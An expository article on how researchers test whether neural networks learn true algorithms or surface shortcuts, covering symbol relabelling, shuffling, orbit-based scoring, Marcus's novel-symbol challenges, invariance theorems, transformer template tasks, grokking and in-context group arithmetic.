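# Testing whether neural networks learn algorithms or surface patterns: relabelled symbols, shuffled order and randomised inputs

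## What the tests ask, and the shortcuts they remove

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an optimisation procedure compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts the parameters until the two mostly agree. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to answer, so a high score does not show which rule the network has learned. The network may carry out the procedure that defines the task, such as adding two numbers column by column, or it may rely on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without carrying out the intended computation. For example, a shortcut may work because one symbol usually appears with one answer, or because the decisive item is usually in the same position.

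To test whether a network has learned an algorithm or a surface pattern, experimenters change the input in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm. They rename the symbols, shuffle the order, draw inputs at random, or test on held-out cases that resemble training cases but have the opposite answer. A network that runs the algorithm should stay as accurate as before, unlike one that relied on a shortcut, which should lose the accuracy it gained that way.

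Neural networks process text and other sequences as tokens, which are units such as words, letters or digits. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it usually learns in training. The training distribution is the probability of each possible input appearing in training, and the test distribution is the equivalent for the inputs used to score the network. If the two distributions are identical, a shortcut that works in training also works in the test, so experimenters cannot detect it from the score.

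### Relabelling and reordering

Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of letters contains a repeat. K D R K does. Rename K to Q, D to M and R to A throughout, and the list becomes Q M A Q, which also contains one. Write σ for the renaming (a one-to-one mapping of the alphabet onto itself), σx for the input x after renaming, and f(x) for the answer. The right answer stays put:

f(σx) = f(x).

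This is invariance. If the question is *which* letter repeats, the right answer changes from K to Q along with the input:

f(σx) = σf(x).

Invariance and equivariance also apply to a reordering π, which moves the items in a list without changing them. Whether a list contains a repeat is invariant, f(πx) = f(x), because the answer stays the same when the list is reordered. The positions of the repeated letters are equivariant, f(πx) = πf(x), because they move with the letters.

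With an equivariant task, the experimenter has to undo the renaming before comparing answers. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) shuffled the four options of multiple-choice science questions and had a language model vote over 16 shuffles. The vote was right on 94.6% of questions when they mapped the chosen letters back to the original options, but on only 24.4%, about chance, without that step.

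An admissible relabelling is one that leaves the task unchanged. If the task is to check whether a list is in alphabetical order, most renamings change it. If the task is to check whether a list contains the same vowel twice, a renaming is admissible only if it maps vowels to vowels. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition. It describes a task by a relation among tokens, and admits exactly those permutations under which tokens stand in the relation if and only if their renamed counterparts do. For example, if the task is to recall which token followed "a" earlier in the sequence, "ab…a → b" can become "uv…u → v", and the same mechanism solves both. If the task draws on memorised facts, a renaming that scrambles the facts produces a different task, and failure on it is not evidence of a shortcut.

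The mapping also has to be one-to-one. If K and D both become Q, the list K D R A gains a repeat. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) gives a short, general proof that forcing a predictor to answer alike on all versions of an input does not worsen its predictions when each version determines the others, but can when a version has lost information. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) tested wrong choices of symmetries by averaging a model's outputs over them. Too small a set left accuracy unchanged, while too large a set, which treated distinct concepts as interchangeable, lowered it. A drop in accuracy is therefore a warning that the assumed symmetry is false.

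All the versions of one input that admissible relabellings and reorderings can produce make up its orbit.

### Does a list of eight letters contain a repeat?

One task is to decide whether a list of eight letters contains a repeat. In half of the lists all the letters differ, and in the other half exactly one letter occurs twice. Comparing every pair of positions takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons. But if the training lists are in alphabetical order, equal letters are always adjacent, so the seven comparisons between neighbours are enough. A network that has learned only this adjacent-position shortcut will score 100% on any number of new sorted lists.

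Shuffling the lists makes the repeated pair equally likely to land in any of the 28 pairs of positions, seven of which are adjacent, so the shortcut detects a quarter of the repeats. It still answers correctly on every list without a repeat, so its score falls to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%.

Only reordering the list exposes this shortcut, because renaming the letters leaves equal ones side by side. A sorted list that begins A A C F might become T T B M, which is no longer alphabetical, but comparing adjacent letters still works. Tahmasebi and Weber observed a milder loss of accuracy in a real network. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) to count the edges in graphs that were always written in one standard format. It was perfect in that format and 85% accurate when they renumbered the nodes and reordered the edges at random. When they instead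 trained the model on random rewritings from the start, it gave the same answers however they wrote the graph.

Another network has the opposite weakness. It was trained on shuffled lists that use only the twenty letters from A to T, and it has a separate detector for each letter, so one responds to two As and another to two Bs. The detectors work wherever the letters appear, so the network still scores 100% when the lists are shuffled or the twenty letters are relabelled among themselves. But training never adjusted a detector for W, so the network answers "no repeat" to a list with two Ws. If all the repeated letters in a test come from U to Z, it is right only on the lists without a repeat, and scores 50%.

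Networks can avoid this by comparing embeddings, because two copies of an unseen letter still have identical embeddings. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) tested a simple network this way, using only symbols that were absent from training. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, also trained networks to judge "same or different" on a fixed set of symbols, then used new symbols for every test input. Networks whose internal representations changed a lot during training needed only a few training symbols to succeed on new ones. Those whose representations barely changed needed far more, and the number grew with the length of the embeddings.

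A solver that is invariant under every relabelling can rely only on which positions hold the same symbol, because renaming preserves nothing else. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) derives a version of this result for a simplified two-layer transformer. If renaming the symbols leaves both the training distribution and the distribution of starting parameters unchanged, idealised training preserves this symmetry, and the network's comparisons of token content reduce to equality tests.

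### Two senses of "neighbouring inputs"

"Neighbours" can mean adjacent items within one input, as in the sorted lists, or whole inputs that resemble each other, such as a test list and a training list that differ in a single letter. A near-neighbour shortcut answers a new case from the answers to the most similar training cases, and it can do well without comparing the letters within the new list. For a given list of eight distinct letters, 8 × 25 = 200 lists differ from it in one place, and 56 of them contain a repeat. Copying the answer of one of the 200 at random would be right 72% of the time.

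Shuffling positions stops a network from relying on comparisons between adjacent positions, but if the training set is dense enough, the network can still copy answers from the nearest training cases. To rule this out, a test can use cases whose nearest training cases have the wrong answer, or a task such as parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even), where changing any one symbol flips the answer. Renamed copies of training cases can also leak into the test set. A symmetry-disjoint split prevents this by keeping every test case out of the orbits of the training cases.

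### Invariant, correct, or computed as intended

"The network learned the algorithm" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that its outputs are invariant, that its outputs are correct on every input, or that its internal steps are those of a given algorithm.

Invariance is the weakest of them. A network that answers "no" to everything is invariant under any change. In the eight-letter task, only four yes-or-no functions are invariant under both relabelling and reordering: always yes, always no, the right answer and its opposite. This is because the two changes together can turn any repeat-free list into any other, and any list with one repeated pair into any other such list, which leaves two orbits. The correct solver is one of the four functions, so invariance is necessary but not sufficient. Language models can also make the same error across different versions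 of a problem. When asked whether an eight-node graph contained a cycle, all four models in Tahmasebi and Weber's experiments leaned towards "yes" on graphs that had none, however the nodes were numbered, and voting over rewritings made the error more frequent.

Solvers can be correct on every input and still follow different steps. One solver compares all 28 pairs, another sorts the list and compares the seven neighbouring pairs, and a third keeps a tally for each of the 26 letters. All three give the same answer for every list of eight letters, so testing outputs alone cannot tell them apart. The tally solver is the separate-detector network with every detector working, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether new letters can appear.

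### The demand for exact correctness

Most machine learning aims for a low average error over some distribution of inputs. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong target for deductive reasoning, where the rules determine the right answer to every well-formed input. They want researchers to adopt exact learning, a criterion Dana Angluin introduced in 1988 that requires correctness on all inputs. In their formulation, the learner minimises the worst expected loss on any single input rather than the average. Doing well on that measure is equivalent to doing well under every test distribution.

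György and colleagues' central example has two rules for comparing a pair of m-bit numbers, "left is at least as large as right" and "left is strictly larger". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random numbers happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With 20-bit numbers that is about one pair in a million, so a network that has learned the wrong rule scores 99.9999%. György and colleagues prove that if two candidate rules disagree on a random input with probability p, then with fewer than 1/(2p) random examples every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of them. For 20-bit numbers this threshold is about 524,000 examples, and each further bit doubles it. The bound holds because the data look the same under both rules until they include an input on which the rules disagree. Some shortcuts are therefore due to the training examples rather than the network.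 Far fewer examples are needed if they are chosen well, and György and colleagues show that 82 would be enough for one simple learner, the maximum-margin linear classifier.

One objection they consider is that current methods keep improving and may become reliable in practice without any change of goal. They accept that this is possible, but answer that as systems gain more agency, even an unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. Verification is a harder problem for them. Checking by brute force that a model correctly compares two 20-bit numbers means running 2⁴⁰ inputs, about a trillion, and they can only suggest formal verification and adversarial testing as possible alternatives. Their criterion is also strict enough that a transformer they trained themselves failed it. The model, which wrote out its reasoning on small logic problems, scored 100% on problems from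 the generator used in training and 99.9% on problems from a different generator.

Testing every input up to some size cannot show that a learner will be correct on longer ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves that if larger inputs produce internal situations that smaller ones never do, a learner that is correct on all the smaller inputs can have a "twin" that gives the same answers on them but a different answer on a larger input. Random sampling can also miss failures. The Neural GPU, a 2015 network, handled random binary arithmetic at 100 times its training length, but later researchers found that it failed on long carries and on highly regular inputs (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, *Differentiable Exact Learning*, 2026).

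Proof that a network has learned an algorithm is possible in narrow settings. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks on step-by-step traces of arithmetic, extracted a finite table of rules from each, and proved the tables equivalent to the target algorithms. Their proof needs further assumptions to cover the networks themselves, and they support those assumptions with experiments. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives guarantees of exact learning for graph algorithms in the idealised limit of infinitely wide networks.

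### Scoring by orbit

A practical measure, stricter than average accuracy but weaker than proof, is to test several versions of each item from its orbit and give credit only if the network solves them all. Suppose a network averages 90% over ten relabellings of every item. If each version fails independently with the same probability, the share of items solved under all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the same tenth of the items fails under every relabelling, the share is 90%. In the second case, the names make no difference and some items are too hard for the network.

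Measured results tend to fall between these extremes. Tahmasebi and Weber tested one language model on counting edges in 24-node graphs, with each graph rewritten in 16 ways. The model answered correctly on 38% of graphs under a random rewriting, but on only 6% under all 16. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every attempt, it would have got all 16 right for fewer than one graph in a million. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaced the constants in competition problems with variables and scored up to five versions of each problem. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8% on the versions and solved every version of 54.9% of the problems, compared with the roughly 25% that independent errors would predict.

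Differences in difficulty between items raise the all-versions score above the independent figure, even when errors within each item are independent. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, similarly cautions that variants of one seed question share its structure and are not fully independent. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a language model that samples its answers may fail a version by chance. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *DynaMath* by giving a model the same version repeatedly. On one question about a shifted absolute-value function, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer to one version in 90% of repetitions and the right answer to another version every time, which rules out chance.

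*VAR-MATH* and *DynaMath* change quantities as well as appearances, so one version of a problem can involve harder arithmetic than another. Relabelling alone avoids this, because every version is equally hard for a solver that ignores names.

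## What theory says about symbols never seen in training

The hardest relabelling test uses names that never appeared in training. The psychologist Gary Marcus posed it as a standing challenge for neural networks in the late 1990s, using two tasks that people find easy.

### Marcus's two tasks

In a task from 1998, the learner has to copy binary numbers after seeing examples such as 01010 → 01010. Every training number is even, so its last digit is always 0, and every test number is odd. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without trouble. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, reran the task on the 32 five-digit binary numbers, using the 16 even ones for training. Their fully connected network, in which every input has its own adjustable weight to every output, copied all the even numbers but only 12% of the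 odd ones on average over 100 training runs.

The failure comes from gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the activity of that weight's input, so if an input is always 0 during training, its weights keep their random starting values. Marcus called this training independence. The network learns each input's weights separately, so nothing it learns about the first four digits carries over to the fifth.

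The training data are also ambiguous, because "copy the first four digits and write 0" fits all 16 examples as well as "copy the number" does. A preference for copying must therefore come from something other than the data. Mitchell and Bowers point out that people prefer copying because they recognise the same digits in the same order in the input and output. If arbitrary symbols replaced the digits at each position, so that !h\*7@ had to become 8j?:y, people would also struggle with an unseen symbol.

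In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants sequences of three syllables with the pattern ABA (ga ti ga) or ABB (ga ti ti). The researchers then played them new syllables in both patterns (wo fe wo and wo fe fe). The infants showed more interest in the pattern they had not heard before, so they had learned something about the arrangement as well as the syllables. Marcus and colleagues also trained a network on the same sequences, but it did not apply the pattern to new syllables, again because training had never changed the weights for those syllables.

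### A theorem about symmetric learners

For years, critics explained such failures by saying that networks could not generalise "outside the training space", a phrase they did not define. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, replaced this informal explanation with a theorem that has a one-line proof.

They treat training and use together as one function. L(D, w) is the score that a learner gives to the input w after training on the data D. Let σ be a one-to-one mapping of the set of inputs onto itself, and let σD be the training data after σ has changed every input and left every label alone. The theorem has two conditions:

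- The data condition is σD = D, which means that the transformation leaves the training data as they were.
- The learner condition is L(σD, σw) = L(D, w), which means that transforming the training data and the test input together makes no difference to the score.

If both hold, then

L(D, w) = L(σD, σw) = L(D, σw).

The left-hand equality is the learner condition, and the right-hand one follows from the data condition. The learner must therefore give w and σw the same score, even if their correct answers differ.

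Suppose the inputs are two-letter words, and a word is good if its letters match. The training words use only the letters A to X. Let σ swap Y and Z when either is the second letter of a word, and leave all other words unchanged. Training words such as CC and CE stay the same, so the data condition holds. However, σ turns YY into YZ, so a learner that meets the learner condition must give both words the same score, although YY is good and YZ is bad.

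This swap is not an admissible relabelling, because renaming a letter in only one position can break a match. The learner fails because it has a symmetry that the task lacks. More training words don't help as long as Y and Z never come second, even if some training words begin with Y or Z.

A fully connected network with the usual one-hot encoding of letters would meet the learner condition. In this encoding, each letter has its own input in each position, which is 1 when the letter is there and 0 otherwise. A two-letter word then needs 52 inputs, and the last two stand for "Y in second place" and "Z in second place". Their weights start as random draws from the same distribution, and training never uses either input, so exchanging them makes no difference on average. A single run can still favour YY or YZ by luck, so Tupper and Shahriari also prove a version for randomised learners, in which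 the average scores over many runs must be equal.

Tupper and Shahriari's experimental results matched the theorem. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the 24 good words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and repeated each experiment 40 times. With one hidden layer and one-hot encoding, the average score was close to 1 for AA but about 0.3 for YY and ZZ, while mismatched words containing Y or Z scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Adding layers did not help. They then encoded each letter as a random pattern of 26 bits, so that new letters shared active inputs with old ones. YY and ZZ now scored above 0.5, but so did the mismatched words YZ and ZY.

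### Which encodings trigger the failure

In linguistics, an identity effect is a rule that depends on whether two parts are identical. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) worked out which networks and encodings meet the learner condition when the task is to learn such a rule.

The encoded input w affects the network's output only through the product Cw, where C is the matrix of first-layer weights. If the swap σ multiplies encoded inputs by a matrix T, a network trained on swapped data computes CTw where it previously computed Cw. If T is also orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, and the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, then CT has the same distribution as C at the start. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that every step of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small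 batches of examples) preserves this match. At the end of training, the score of σw in the swapped run therefore has the same distribution as the score of w in the original run, which is the learner condition for randomised training.

The proof that the network fails requires exchanging two letters to be an orthogonal operation, which depends on the encoding. One-hot codes meet this condition because the swap only exchanges two inputs. So does any set of codes that have length one and are at right angles to each other, because the swap is then a reflection. If the codes are not at right angles, the swap is generally not orthogonal, and the proof no longer applies.

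The network still can't distinguish some identical pairs from non-identical ones when the codes overlap, provided they have enough dimensions. If α and β are vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other and to the codes of all 24 training letters, the same argument shows that the network must give (α, α) and (α, β) the same score. Brugiapaglia and colleagues acknowledge the objection that α and β probably don't encode any letter, so the inputs may not count as valid words.

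They tested three encodings: one-hot codes, random codes at right angles to one another, and codes that represent each letter by turning on three of 26 bits. Feedforward networks (in which signals pass straight from input to output) showed no sign of the rule on new letters with one-hot or right-angled codes. With three-bit codes they generalised partially, and on average scored YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY. Tupper and Shahriari had seen no such effect with their random bit patterns, but the two experiments also used different activation functions and training algorithms, so the encoding may not explain the difference. LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the letters one at a time, showed the same trend as the feedforward networks, but the three-bit codes helped them less.

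Brugiapaglia and colleagues also state a theorem for recurrent networks, but it has a counterexample. A recurrent network applies the same weights C to both letters. A network that outputs the squared distance between Cu and Cv, where u and v are the codes of the first and second letters, meets the theorem's conditions. Yet it outputs 0 for YY and, because the weights for Y and Z start out random, a positive number for YZ. The proof shows that C and its swapped version have the same distribution, but then invalidly substitutes one for the other in an expression that contains both. For networks that share weights between positions, the LSTM experiment is therefore the only evidence of failure. The counterexample fits the finding that simple networks can judge "same or different" on new symbols by comparing embeddings.

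### Mitchell and Bowers's reply

Mitchell and Bowers agree with Marcus that training independence is the problem, but deny that it applies to all neural networks. They avoid it by using convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, in which the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. In the copying task, whatever the filter learns about the first four digits therefore also applies to the fifth. The convolutional network copied 100% of the odd numbers.

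For the ABA and ABB patterns, they applied convolution to a grid with a row for each of the 12 words and a column for each of the three time steps, using the same filters on every row. In "wo fe wo", the row for "wo" is 1, 0, 1 because the word comes first and third, and any other word in those places would produce the same row. The network takes the strongest response over all rows. It classified every test sequence correctly, compared with 45% for the same network without shared weights. The test had only four sequences, but the design guarantees that the network treats new words the same way as old ones.

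Tupper and Shahriari's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the network no longer meets the learner condition. In a two-letter version of the grid, YY puts 1, 1 in the row for Y, while YZ puts 1, 0 in the row for Y and 0, 1 in the row for Z. A shared filter can tell these apart. Swapping the two whole rows still makes no difference to the network, but that swap turns YY into ZZ, which is also a good word.

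This approach requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance. In the earlier paper *Harnessing the Symmetry of Convolutions for Systematic Generalisation*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) justified this constraint by arguing that names are arbitrary, so permuting them should not change symbolic processing. They add that the same constraint would badly impair a network that reads blood pressure, because the particular values matter there. Their results show that networks trained by gradient descent can generalise to new symbols, but leave open whether a network would discover the symmetry without help.

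### Transformers on template tasks

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and its attention mechanism compares tokens within the same input to determine how much each position draws on the others. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that these properties are enough to handle unseen symbols in a large family of problems, which they call template tasks.

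A template is a string that contains placeholders, called wildcards. The template ααβST matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, because different wildcards must stand for different symbols. It also doesn't match QQSST, because S already appears in the template. Each template has a label, and each training example is a template whose wildcards have been replaced with random symbols. For example, "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label +1, and the same program ending in "print(β)" has the label −1. The test uses variable names that don't appear in training. Judging whether two letters are the same is also a template task, with the templates αα and αβ.

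Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols in such tasks, however much training data they get. The proof again relies on a symmetry of the training process. For transformers with numerical labels they prove the opposite. With n training examples, the error on any string that matches a template is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). The constants c and C depend on the task and the network's settings but not on n or ρ.

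ρ measures the diversity of the data. It is 1 divided by the highest probability, in any one template, that a particular symbol fills a wildcard. If the two-letter task uses 24 equally likely letters, each letter appears in an αβ word with probability 2/24, so ρ is 12. Adding more words made from the same 24 letters reduces only the first term of the bound. Halving the second term requires four times as many letters, or 96. The theorem gives no value for C, so an experimenter can't use it to work out how many letters are enough.

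The proof concerns a one-layer transformer in the limit of infinite width, with only its last layer trained. Its prediction for a new string then depends only on how similar that string is to each training string. For a fully connected network, similarity depends on how many positions of the two strings hold the same symbol. The new string CC shares no letters with AA or AB, so it is equally similar to both, and similarity doesn't indicate which template it came from. Attention also gives the transformer access to a grid that records which positions *within* a string hold the same symbol. The grid for CC is the same as for AA but different from the one for AB. CC therefore has the same pattern of similarities as the other αα words, and gets approximately their average label. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that this works for any finite set of templates, provided that no string matches two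 of them.

Their experiments showed that ordinary transformers need a surprising amount of data for this, even with just two templates. Based on their proof, Boix-Adserà and colleagues made a small change to attention, which normally compares tokens using a learned matrix product, W_K W_Qᵀ. They replaced this product with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number for each attention head (each unit that makes its own comparison). The added term raises or lowers the score wherever two positions hold the same token, so the network has less to learn. On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed about a tenth of the data.

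### Copying a new symbol

The result changes when the answer is itself a symbol. The simplest such task is to output the same symbol that was given as input. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single attention layer and very long embeddings, the very start of training reduces error on the training symbols but not on a new one. This is because the early updates to the weights that determine the output are combinations of the training symbols' embeddings, and a new symbol's embedding, when long, is almost at right angles to all of them. In their experiments, larger models did worse.

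Adding a second trainable number b to each head corrects this. The product W_V W_Oᵀ, which determines what a head passes on, becomes W_V W_Oᵀ + bI, so the head can pass on a token unchanged. With this term, the error on new symbols falls from the start of training.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia text with and without the two extra numbers per attention head, 288 in all. Adding them reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The change therefore did no harm on ordinary text, though it helped less when the model had more data.

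### How token symmetries shape training

The positive theorem for template tasks applies when only the last layer is trained. Musat and colleagues instead analyse attention layers that all train at once, on tasks where the network predicts the next token from a list of short blocks. These tasks include looking up what followed a given token, chaining such lookups, and inverting a permutation. A separate impossibility result also concerns inverting a permutation.

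Like Tupper and Shahriari, Musat and colleagues start from the observation that a relabelling can't change the average gradient if it leaves the data distribution unchanged and the network treats all tokens alike. In their setting, though, the relabelling applies at every position, so it respects the task and restricts the network in a useful way. They prove that these gradients can only build weights out of a few elementary operations. The network can match a token with itself or with a fixed partner, match a position with itself, or look back a set number of places, and later layers can apply these operations to whatever earlier layers retrieved. Weights that start in this form keep it throughout training. For a network with two layers of one attention head each, 28 numbers are enough to describe the weights.

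The proof needs several assumptions:

- The pairs of associated tokens are fully interchangeable.
- The blocks stand at random distances from each other.
- Rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence.
- The embeddings of different common tokens are at right angles and have equal length.
- The matrices that compare tokens act as a single learnable matrix.
- The matrices that determine what each head passes on are fixed.

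It also concerns the average gradient over all possible data rather than over a finite sample. It shows that weights of the special form keep that form, but not that training from an ordinary random start leads to it. Musat and colleagues observed training reach that form from a random start only in experiments.

In their two-layer network, learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions. Three of them combine into an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. This works for any token. The fourth direction stores each common token's usual partner, which is a shortcut that cannot work for a new symbol. The network learned the shortcut first, and that slowed down the general mechanism. Musat and colleagues prove that once the shortcut is in place, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

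f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

of its former size, where f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. (The formula is exact in the limit of a large vocabulary and a fully learned shortcut.) With 10% rare tokens and 20% exceptions, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the data contain neither, it is zero, and nothing pushes the network towards a rule that would survive new names.

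Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long context makes the gradient for the induction head about b times as large. When Musat and colleagues retrained the network with its weights confined to the four directions, it learned much as it had without the constraint. With a third layer, the network could build an induction head in three ways, and its starting weights determined which one it used.

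### How far the theorems reach

Tupper and Shahriari's theorem applies to every learner that meets its conditions. Overlapping codes or shared weights can violate those conditions, and so can pretraining. A language model fine-tuned on words containing only the letters A to X has already processed text containing Y and Z, so its weights for those two letters are no longer interchangeable random draws. To apply the theorem, one would have to count the pretraining text as part of the training data D, and ordinary text changes if Y and Z are swapped.

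Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to distinguish the templates αβα and αββ, and the pretrained version reached a lower test error than one with random starting weights. During pretraining, some of its attention heads had developed weights resembling the added term aI. They suggest that these heads may explain the advantage.

The transformer results also have limits. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave open how much data and width a transformer of realistic size needs for a given set of templates. Their proof about copying covers only the start of training on one-symbol inputs, with a fixed set of training symbols, so it does not show that a fully trained language model cannot copy a new word. The choice of training data alone can matter a great deal. In Musat and colleagues' experiments, rare tokens had no lasting embedding to memorise, and the networks learned to look them up in context.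 Training on symbols whose meaning changes in every example is based on the same idea.

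## Training on symbols whose meaning changes in every example

Early experiments on how small networks learn arithmetic usually gave each number its own token and kept the assignment fixed throughout training. The tokens were arbitrary, but the network could learn what each one stood for and store that in the token's embedding. If the assignment changes with every training example, a stored meaning is useless, and the network has to use the input to work out what each token stands for.

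### Arithmetic with fixed tokens

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes before 6. In one run on division, with half of the table as training data, accuracy on the training entries was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other entries took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

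In this design, two tables that differ only in the names of their symbols are equally hard to learn. Multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p gives the same table as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. For example, modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, so multiplying them means adding their exponents modulo 4. Division matches subtraction in the same way, and the two needed about the same amount of training data in the experiments.

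What the network learns does depend on the names, though. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its embeddings placed the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding holds the sine and cosine of that angle. Later layers combine the two numbers through identities such as

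cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

so addition becomes rotation. Each candidate answer c then gets a score built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which are largest when c is the right answer. The network used five frequencies. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how training produces such features in a two-layer fully connected network.

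This is a real algorithm for modular addition, but it fails if someone renames the tokens after training. If the tokens for 5 and 60 trade places, the network still rotates by the old angles, so it adds 60 where it should add 5. The swap is not admissible, so this failure is not evidence of a shortcut. The only renamings that preserve the addition table modulo 113 are the 112 that multiply every number by the same non-zero constant. An experimenter who wants every renaming to be admissible has to change the task.

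### A new assignment for every sequence

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) made this change using groups. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element it combines with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

Todd and colleagues drew their training data from two families of groups. The cyclic group Cₙ works like addition modulo n, and the dihedral group Dₙ consists of the n rotations and n reflections of a regular n-sided polygon. They used C₃ to C₁₀ and D₃ to D₅, so no group had more than ten elements.

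For each training sequence, their program picks one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total and randomly assigns each element a different token from a set of 16 letters. It then draws 200 products, called facts, and writes each in the form "xy=z". The letter g might be the identity in one sequence and a 90-degree rotation in the next. There are 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways to permute the letters. They trained their main model, a transformer with four layers and eight attention heads per layer, to predict the next token.

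The task is now equivariant under every renaming of the 16 letters. But all the letters appear in training, so the experiment tests new meanings for familiar tokens, whereas the theory of template tasks covers tokens that the network has never seen.

A high score on ordinary sequences would prove little, because the answer is often already in the input. A group of ten elements has only 100 products, so a sequence of 200 facts contains many repeats. Todd and colleagues found that the network could copy the answer to about 90% of queries after 200 facts, and to 45% after 50. So they also tested it on sequences without the queried product xy or its reverse, yx. The network was still almost always right. Its accuracy on these queries was low early in training, then rose abruptly. The network needed more facts for larger groups.

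### Solving by elimination

One way to answer such a query is to rule out every element but one. Take the group C₃, which is addition modulo 3, and let k stand for 0, m for 1 and p for 2. The sequence contains two facts:

- mm=p (1 + 1 = 2)
- mk=m (1 + 0 = 1)

The query is mp=. Neither mp nor pm appears earlier, so there is no answer to copy. But by the cancellation law, combining m with different elements of a group always gives different results. If mx and my were equal, cancelling m from both sides with its inverse would leave x = y. The answer therefore can't be p, which is the result of mm, or m, which is the result of mk. Only three letters appear in the facts, so the answer must be k. In numbers, 1 + 2 = 3, which wraps round to 0.

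Renaming k to p, m to k and p to m turns the facts into kk=m and kp=k, and the query into km=. The same reasoning rules out m and k, leaving p, which is the old answer under its new name. The letter m stood for 1 in the first sequence and stands for 2 in the second, so a fixed position for m on a circle would not have helped. The elimination depends only on which letters belong together and which results already appear beside m (or k, after the renaming), so it never uses the numbers.

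### Five rules and how much they explain

If a sequence contains both dp=p and dc=c, the network could answer dp= by copying the first fact, or by recognising from the second that d is the identity. Todd and colleagues separated the possibilities with five test sets, each made of sequences that contain the facts a particular rule needs:

- *Verbatim copying* repeats the answer to an identical earlier fact.
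- *Commutative copying* answers ba= from ab=c.
- *Identity recognition* answers xy= with x if an earlier fact, such as zy=z, shows that y is the identity.
- *Cancellation* is the elimination described above.
- *Associativity* chains facts together. Given ab=c, bd=e and cd=f, the answer to ae= is f, because a(bd) = (ab)d = cd.

Except in the first set, they removed facts that would allow an easier form of copying. The network's accuracy depended on the number of facts in the sequence:

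| Test set | 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60% | 40% |

At 50 facts the network is close to perfect on four of the five sets. Accuracy on cancellation then declines, which is odd because extra facts can only help a solver that applies the rule. Accuracy on held-out queries about C₃ also starts to fall after 25 facts. This may be because training hardly ever includes long sequences without the queried fact. If the program draws 200 facts evenly from the nine products of C₃, the chance that a given product and its reverse are both missing is almost zero. For a group with ten elements the chance is about 2%, and on D₅ the network is nearly perfect at 200 facts. Training may therefore have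 taught the network to rely on copying in the long sequences where copying had almost always worked.

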